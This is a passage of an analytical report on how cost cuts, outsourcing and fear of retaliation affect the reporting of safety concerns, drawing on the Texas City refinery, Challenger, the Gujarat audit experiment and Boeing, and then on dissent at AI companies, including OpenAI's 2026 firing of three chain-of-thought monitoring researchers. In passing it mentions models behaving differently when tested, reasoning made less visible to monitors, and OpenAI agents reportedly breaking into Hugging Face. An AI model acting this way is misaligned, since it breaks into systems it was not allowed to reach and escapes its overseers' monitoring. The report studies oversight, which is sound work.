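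This comparison can't isolate the effect of cuts, because BP had acquired four of the five refineries through mergers and they may have differed before BP set its targets. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five, including Cherry Point. Employees there may have felt free to report problems, but their reports could improve safety only if BP fixed the problems.

When accidents are rare, it is hard to judge a safety cut by whether an accident follows. In 1989, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a shuttle flight had between a 97% and a 99% chance of success. If cuts doubled the risk of losing a shuttle from 1% to 2% per flight, the chance of 34 flights in a row without a loss would fall only from 71% (0.99^34) to 50% (0.98^34). A manager could easily see 34 successes and wrongly conclude that the cuts were harmless.

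An accident is also weak evidence that cuts made flights more dangerous. Even at the lower risk, NASA would have had a 29% chance of losing at least one shuttle in 34 flights. It lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, so its accident rate was lower in the period that included the deep cuts of the 1990s. NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger, which could have made flights safer while the cuts made them more dangerous. Two accidents are too few to separate these effects.

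A better test would compare many companies, including those that cut spending and had no accident. Researchers could measure safety by workplace injuries, which companies have to record, but by that measure Texas City would have looked safe in 2004. Its injury rate improved while leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The under-reporting that Probst and colleagues found among insecure workers could also hide injuries.

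Counting leaks and equipment failures as well as injuries would give a fuller picture. It would still be hard to distinguish the effects of financial pressure from those of bad management, which can cause both financial losses and accidents.

### Warnings that look clear afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The Chemical Safety Board already knew which tower had overflowed when it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. Before the explosion, the refinery's managers had to pick out that danger from many others. Their process safety staff handled 1,500 to 2,000 proposed changes a year, and a separate programme collected 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour in 2004.

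Some warnings were also less precise than they seem now. The 2005 business plan predicted that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. This came true within days, but 23 workers had died there in 30 years, so anyone who knew the site's history could reasonably have forecast another death. The plan did not identify the tower or the start-up. In 1990, a committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine predicted that NASA would probably lose another shuttle "in the next several years", but NASA did not lose one until 13 years later.

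The best evidence against hindsight bias is a specific warning, recorded beforehand, that called for a particular action. The supervisor's email about a second operator and the Thiokol engineers' warning about cold weather both meet this standard. But managers may also have received specific warnings that turned out to be wrong, and inquiries have less reason to report those. Without knowing how many false alarms there were, we cannot say how often the managers should have listened.

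Nobody needed to predict an accident to see that O-ring damage, once rare, was now appearing on most flights. NASA could have investigated the damage without grounding the shuttle first, so the commission's criticism seems fair even allowing for hindsight.

### How similar are AI companies?

The Texas City refinery became more dangerous partly because its equipment was wearing out, which does not happen to an AI model. A company that spends less on testing may still have a safe model. But a new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so the company may need more testing just to know as much about it as it did about the old one. An AI company could therefore end up knowing less about its models even if it does not cut testing.

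The largest AI companies are also in a different financial position. NASA's budget was shrinking in real terms, and BP wanted to limit its capital spending on refining. The AI companies' revenues have grown quickly, and they are mainly under pressure to release models sooner. That pressure is more like NASA's before Challenger, when the agency was trying to fly more often with fewer safety staff, although AI companies' safety teams may not have shrunk.

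Investigators of older industries also have clearer standards to apply. BP's own guidelines required experienced staff to be available during a start-up, so the Chemical Safety Board could show that BP had broken its own rules that day. There is much less agreement about how many evaluators an AI company needs or how long they should test a model. This makes it harder to prove that a cut has gone too far, and managers can more easily dismiss an evaluator's objection as opinion.

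AI companies can repeat many tests thousands of times, an advantage over NASA, which had to learn about its O-rings from a couple of dozen flights. But repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing, as BP's injury rate did, or if a model behaves differently when tested.

The findings about how warnings are passed on within an organization probably apply to AI companies better than the findings about equipment do. An AI company can also put its safety staff under the people they are supposed to check, leave them out of an important meeting, or shorten their doubts in a summary for executives. It can repeat NASA's mistake of treating an experimental technology as routine because the last few launches went well.

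## Does outsourcing change what gets reported?

NASA and BP both relied heavily on contractors, but the inquiries into their accidents could not separate the effects of outsourcing from those of budget cuts and bad management. Evidence from other industries suggests four ways outsourcing could change what a company hears about hazards. Outside checkers may want to please the company that pays them. Information that one team used to hold may be split between organisations. The company may lose the expertise to understand what outsiders tell it. Contract workers may keep quiet because they are easy to replace.

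The evidence on payment is the strongest, because it includes a large randomised experiment. There is much less evidence on whether contract workers report fewer hazards than employees doing the same work.

### When companies pay their own checkers

An auditor who depends on a client for work has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies issuing the debt. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

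Their own experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

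Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for the new system and left the rest as they were. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
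- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat readings at factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect them. There, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. According to the repeat readings, 59% of factories exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory would pass without looking unusually clean:

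| System | Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings within the limits about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system reduced this gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked in the new one. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

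About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limits. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

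The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher pay and repeat readings, so the experiment cannot show how much each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked separately. Auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before if there had been no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still have helped them win clients if they had not been randomly assigned.

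There is a little more evidence about the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the increase.

An AI evaluator's report is harder to check than a pollution reading, because two honest evaluators can run the same test on the same model and may still disagree about whether the result is dangerous. AI evaluation is also a smaller market than auditing in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 firms took part each year and competed on price. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to keep auditors more honest in a concentrated market, but they say recent US history shows that reputation is not enough without regulation.

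The Gujarat results are therefore weak evidence of how often AI evaluators skew their findings. But they show that certifying checkers and limiting how long they work for the same company can fail to prevent skewed reporting when the company still chooses its checker, as AI developers do.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Regulators can create this conflict too, by outsourcing their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it authorises some Boeing employees to do part of the checking on its behalf by approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting production. Boeing pays these employees, although they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

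Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically in response to a single faulty sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA apparently failed to tell the agency something important.

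In 2016, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data. Boeing did not address them properly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. In another case, four employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

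The employee who worried about MCAS in 2016 raised the concern only within Boeing, and fear may not have been the reason. The committee says that not all four cases broke FAA rules, so some of these employees may not have thought they had to tell the regulator.

More direct evidence of fear comes from Boeing's November 2016 survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. More than 520 people took part, and of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. Many respondents evidently knew the procedure but were afraid to use it.

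Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners and was not specifically about the 737 MAX. The survey therefore cannot show that pressure kept anyone quiet about MCAS.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review, which the FAA published in 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. It draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and meetings at six Boeing sites. By then, Boeing had moved the employees who acted for the FAA into a separate reporting structure. The panel found that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so through decisions about pay and the order of furloughs. Some of the engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported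 to their old ones.

Some interviewees said their managers treated them differently, or their assignments changed without their asking, after they complained of interference. According to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, some employees did not get an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. Boeing said it strictly prohibited retaliation. The interviews show that the fear persisted, but not how common retaliation was. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024.

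Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes another survey, which Boeing commissioned from an outside firm. Concerns about pressure and retaliation appeared to be lessening, but nearly a quarter of respondents still feared retaliation for raising safety issues. That figure is not directly comparable with the 29% from 2016, which was about reporting undue pressure.

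Returning the work to the regulator would not necessarily remove the fear of reporting problems. In a survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 34% named fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues, and 49% believed the agency would not address such concerns. They do not depend on Boeing for their pay, but according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*, they said that companies would complain to the agency's leaders or to Congress about safety staff who got in their way. Only a quarter of the more than 7,000 people who received the survey replied, and the most dissatisfied may have been more likely to reply.

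### Facts in different places

A company can also miss a danger even when everyone is willing to talk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps information from its own members, even if nobody conceals anything. People work in separate departments or firms, see only what their job requires, and pass on summaries.

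In March 2016, for example, the managers of Boeing's 737 MAX programme approved a redesign that made the MCAS software more powerful at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Someone who knew about both the redesign and the request could have asked whether pilots needed to be told about the stronger version.

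Structural secrecy is only part of the explanation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also accuses Boeing of deliberately withholding information, though it could not tell whether the company had coordinated the redesign with the change to the manual. Some of the gaps were inside the FAA, where the offices responsible for certifying the plane communicated poorly, a problem an organisation can have even if it outsources nothing.

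Outsourcing creates more gaps between people who each know part of a problem, because contracts and trade secrets limit what they may tell each other. Suppose an outside evaluator notices that an AI model behaves oddly in long tasks, and an engineer at the developer knows that a recent change in training might have caused it. They might connect the two facts in a short conversation if they worked in the same team. But when they work for different organisations, the evaluator may not know the engineer exists, and the engineer may see only the evaluator's final score.

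Bringing the evaluator and the company closer together could make the evaluator less independent. At Boeing, the rules against interference seem to have discouraged some people from talking. The FAA panel heard that engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with colleagues who could act for the regulator, and that others might see a heated discussion as interference. The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that employees in this role could mentor colleagues and help them prepare evidence without giving up their independence.

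### Losing the skill to judge

A company that outsources safety work still has to understand the results, which is harder if the people who used to do the work have left. A manager may read that a model passed a test without knowing that the test was too easy or what to ask next. The loss of expertise can take years to become obvious, because at first the company still has experienced staff who can spot a weak report. But junior employees no longer learn by doing the work, so nobody is ready to replace the experts when they retire.

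The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated so much to Boeing that it had become less able to oversee the company. In the survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry. These judgements are evidence of a problem, but neither compares the FAA's skills before and after it delegated the work.

The FAA panel found that experienced people were leaving both Boeing and the FAA and were not being adequately replaced. At Boeing, the remaining experts had to do more of the checking, which could leave them less time to train others. The panel also doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee Boeing's new safety management system.

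Outsourcing is only one way for a company to lose the people who would understand a warning. Boeing lost some of its human factors expertise without outsourcing it. Its specialists, who study how pilots use and misunderstand equipment, had once worked closely together in the Seattle area and set the standard for the industry. According to the panel, their influence declined after Boeing reorganised and decentralised, cut staff and moved its headquarters.

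Hiring outsiders can also add skills, such as when an AI developer brings in biologists. The danger is greater when outsiders replace employees who knew how the company's models and tests worked. But even a company that never had its own biologist needs someone who can judge the quality of an outside biologist's report.

Gujarat's new system depended on independent engineers who could repeat the auditors' readings, which allowed the regulator to catch false ones. If the auditors had been the only people who knew how to take readings, the regulator could have threatened to check their work but could not have done so.

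### Contract workers who are easy to replace

A company can often get rid of a contract worker by asking the contractor to send someone else or by letting the contract run out. It may not have to give a reason, so the worker may find it hard to prove retaliation. The contractor's managers may also discourage complaints, because an annoyed client could cancel the whole contract and put everyone else on it out of work.

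Some evidence from Boeing fits this account. ArcaMax reports that contractors in the unit that did the FAA's work felt that the scrutiny of their jobs depended on positive reports. Rho and colleagues also found that insecure workers in nonstandard jobs spoke up less. But neither result shows that contract workers report fewer hazards than permanent employees doing the same work.

The FAA panel noticed that both contract workers and employees at Boeing took most of their concerns to managers and avoided the formal reporting systems. The managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the company's safety system, so the panel could not verify whether anyone had resolved them. A count of formal reports alone would have missed many of the concerns that both groups raised.

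Research on the safety of contract labour does not settle the question either. The John Gray Institute at Lamar University studied US refineries and petrochemical plants for OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The study reached no firm conclusion about whether greater use of contract workers threatened plants' safety records, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990).

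Even a clear difference in accident rates would not show who was more willing to report. Contract workers may do the more dangerous jobs, and some accidents go unrecorded. Suppose 1,000 contract workers have 60 accidents in a year and report half of them, while 1,000 employees have 40 and report three-quarters. Both groups would report 30 accidents, and a manager relying on those reports would see no difference in safety or honesty. To detect it, researchers would need a separate count of accidents, like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

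Outsiders also differ in how easy they are to replace. An AI company could find new raters much more easily than it could replace METR. A specialist evaluator with several clients can afford to lose one. If a critical report raises the risk of losing a developer by 10 percentage points, a firm that earns 60% of its income from that developer loses 6% of its income on average, while a firm that earns 5% from it loses 0.5%.

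### When outsiders hear more

Outsiders may say things that employees are afraid to say, partly because they do not have to keep working with the people they criticised after the project ends. They may also notice practices that employees have come to see as normal. Employees sometimes tell outsiders what they would not tell their boss, as many BP workers did when consultants visited Texas City.

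Boeing's critics relied heavily on such channels. The House committee set up a hotline for whistleblowers and received information from many of them. Bloomberg reported that Congress got the results of the 2016 survey from an individual, and that Boeing had not included them in the documents it formally provided. Without that person, the public might never have learned how many employees felt pressure.

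But an outsider may be ignored more easily than an employee. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, warned his general manager in June 2018 that overwork and schedule pressure were making the planes less safe. He got a meeting five weeks later, but Boeing kept increasing production. After retiring, he wrote to the chief executive and then to every board member, and he says no board member replied. He also wrote to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only after members of Congress pressed it.

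Pierson had already spoken up as an employee, so he did not need to retire to do it. Retiring left him with no position inside the company from which to follow up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, but Boeing and the FAA could not have known that before investigating those problems.

Many companies offer a hotline for reporting concerns, run either in-house or by an outside firm. The argument for an outside firm is that it can withhold the caller's name and that its staff do not work for the caller's boss. An outside hotline might have helped at Boeing, where employees told the FAA panel that they did not trust the anonymity of the company's internal reporting programme, Speak Up.

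An outside firm cannot protect callers much if the company handles their reports badly. The panel found that Boeing managers might have to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain, where they also decided people's pay. An anonymous technical concern can still reveal who raised it, because only a few people may have seen the test it concerns. The operator who takes the call may also not know enough to judge how serious the concern is or to ask for the details an investigator would need.

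The panel preferred a programme that Boeing already had in Washington state under a joint agreement with the machinists' union and the FAA. It recommended extending the programme to all of Boeing's sites, noting that confidential reporting systems that did not punish people had been useful at other companies.

None of this evidence from Boeing compares an internal hotline with an external one. The number of calls would be a poor measure, like any raw count of concerns. A company with many sites could learn more by switching a random selection of them to an outside operator. It could compare how many reports investigators confirmed between the two groups, and ask employees at every site whether they had noticed a hazard and told nobody.

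## Can employees of AI companies speak openly about safety?

Senior researchers at Anthropic have said in public, under their own names, that AI could kill everyone. It is less clear whether employees of AI companies can safely object to a particular model or decision of their employer. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had warned colleagues about a new kind of model design, and the company and the researchers disagree about why. Most of the other evidence comes from people who resigned or agreed to an interview, so we can learn little from it about those who kept quiet.

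### What AI workers told researchers

Three studies from 2019 to 2022 asked people in the technology industry what happened when they raised ethical concerns. Participants mostly worried about bias, privacy or military uses of software, not catastrophes, and the leading AI companies have changed a lot since then.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations whose work included making AI products fairer or more accountable, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Many said the subject could be a "taboo topic". One was asked "Whose job is this?" when bringing up unfair algorithms. Organisations usually acted only when outsiders forced them to, so some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. Volunteers sometimes risked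 their careers to investigate a model that was about to launch, and had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 did not allow recording because they thought it could endanger their jobs.

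The interviewees described colleagues as friendly but busy. Product managers controlled time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. One interviewee said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another had left a company after realising that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower and would have no protection. No such problem had arisen by the time he left, so the company had no objection on record.

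Frequent reorganisations made matters worse because the ethics staff had little formal authority and depended on people who knew and trusted them. A reorganisation could suddenly break up those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. OpenAI's Preparedness team has changed heads less often, but its staff may have had a similar problem.

Managers who never hear about ethical problems can easily believe there are none. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that the company was well managed and that ethical problems "rarely surface", but academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

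For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software, and interviewed 21 of them. Money and immigration status affected what people felt able to do. One interviewee pointed out that Indian workers on a common US work visa may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. Having savings, or parents who could help, made it easier to object.

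The size of the concern mattered too. When one engineer reported a possible error in safety software for cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data entry mistake. Another engineer objected to his employer's whole business, payday lending, and concluded, "It's not really a concern you can raise." Contractors and consultants also had to please clients. One consultant warned that a feature would wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client did not care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't build it.

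Some people got their way. One engineer refused to rush out an update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and the managers reconsidered the update. Others quietly did the work badly on purpose, which a manager could mistake for incompetence. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they make no claim about how common this is.

According to IT Brew (2026), more than half of the 421 software developers in a more recent survey regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their employer put them in a compromising position. The survey covered developers in general, not AI company employees specifically, and the second finding reflects only what they said they would do.

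The three interview studies support the view that reorganisations make concerns harder to pass on. They did not follow people who stayed at a company after layoffs, so they can't show whether job cuts make AI workers less likely to raise concerns.

### Agreements that kept former employees quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their equity, which could be worth far more than their salary. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. In May 2024, after the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

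The agreements bound people who had left, but they could also affect those who stayed. Employees who don't know why a colleague resigned cannot tell whether the colleague had found a problem they should look into.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and they wanted better protection for whistleblowers. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that the company had used illegally restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements (Press Herald, 2024).

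Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the whistleblowers for offering few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. The criticism is fair, because readers could not check a general accusation of recklessness. But someone bound by a confidentiality agreement may be unable to give the details that would make a warning convincing, and the company can then dismiss the warning as vague.

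Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Such pressure can keep a concern from becoming public even if the company doesn't fire or threaten anyone.

### Why people resigned

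Some of OpenAI's safety staff left because arguing inside the company had not worked. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching what he called a breaking point. He had told them what he thought and they had not changed course to his satisfaction, so his case is more evidence that raising concerns was futile than that staff were afraid to raise them. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence.

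Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic that summer. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

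Two researchers still at Anthropic then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, called him "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. He also said current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that people at AI companies tend to be more worried the more senior they are.

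Such candour is unusual, and it is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can discuss extinction in public, but weaker evidence that they could criticise a particular Anthropic model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown that month, so Hubinger and Marks were not contradicting him about the danger. Their statements also revealed no trade secrets. An employee who wanted to say that a specific test was inadequate might have to reveal how the model works, and would be criticising a colleague's work by name.

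### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led an influential paper that urged AI companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author.

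By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with roughly two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

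Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said he had complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records, and Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

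On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

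The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. OpenAI said that day, without naming anyone, that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, along with their own accounts of the meetings:

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's response |
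|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

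All three said they had never shared confidential information outside OpenAI or received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denied giving The Information anything confidential. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning over several months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

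OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping its most advanced models monitorable, and promised to go ahead with embedding outside assessors in the company.

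### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm resulted. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but gave no details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard, unless OpenAI objected to something she did afterwards.

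A company may have good reasons to say little, such as protecting former employees' privacy, avoiding a lawsuit or protecting the information it thinks someone leaked. But outsiders then have only OpenAI's word that a serious breach occurred.

The researchers have not shown that OpenAI fired them for their views either. Their main evidence is that they had been arguing for more outside scrutiny and more readable models shortly before they lost their jobs. The timing is suspicious, but the same work put them in regular contact with outsiders, so they would have been among the first people questioned in an honest leak investigation. The disappearing messages may have erased evidence that would have cleared or incriminated them. Korbak said that using such messages is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

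OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake. Balesni later said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Even if it was, OpenAI's remaining employees could draw the same lesson.

How OpenAI treats other people who break the same rules would help show whether it retaliated. Suppose that 50 employees had discussed work on Signal with disappearing messages, and OpenAI fired the three who had campaigned for outside scrutiny and warned the rest. That would be strong evidence of retaliation, even though all three had broken a rule. If OpenAI had also fired several people who had never objected to anything, its account would be much more believable. The company could disclose these numbers without revealing what anyone leaked. Even a real breach of the rules would not rule out retaliation under the US nuclear regulator's standard,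 which requires only that raising a safety concern be part of the reason for the firing.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

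### An earlier dispute over a leak

OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, he had already received an official warning for sharing a memo with the board after a major security incident. In the memo, he described the risk that spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal OpenAI's models and research secrets. Before his dismissal, investigators asked him at length about his views on safety and whether the Superalignment team was loyal to the company.

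Wang had such cases in mind when she wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In both disputes, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing information, and the researchers said they had shared nothing harmful. But safety researchers probably talk to outsiders more than most employees do, because much of their field works in universities and nonprofits. They would therefore come under suspicion more often even if OpenAI treated everyone alike. Testing for bias would require comparing them with other employees who talk to outsiders as much, such as those who work with customers or academic partners.

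### Were colleagues afraid to speak?

The three researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Journal that colleagues were saying they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI, but it is second-hand, and Korbak has an interest in the dismissals looking harmful. He also hears from a skewed group, because employees who trust OpenAI's account have less reason to contact him.

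OpenAI's leaders said that "safety and research debates happen every day" and are often highly critical. But they have an interest in saying so, and they would be unlikely to know about concerns that people were keeping from them.

Before the dismissals, OpenAI employees could evidently dissent in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected recent posts by the three. Balesni had written, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after researchers raised concerns about it internally.

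All of this happened before 1 October, so it shows how open OpenAI was until then but not whether that changed. The earlier openness may even have made the dismissals more frightening, because the three had been conspicuously outspoken and one had publicly praised the company for allowing it.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* is often taken as another sign of open dissent. The three researchers wrote in their letter that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed it in July, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. Almost 1,400 people eventually signed, and Wang estimated that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies.

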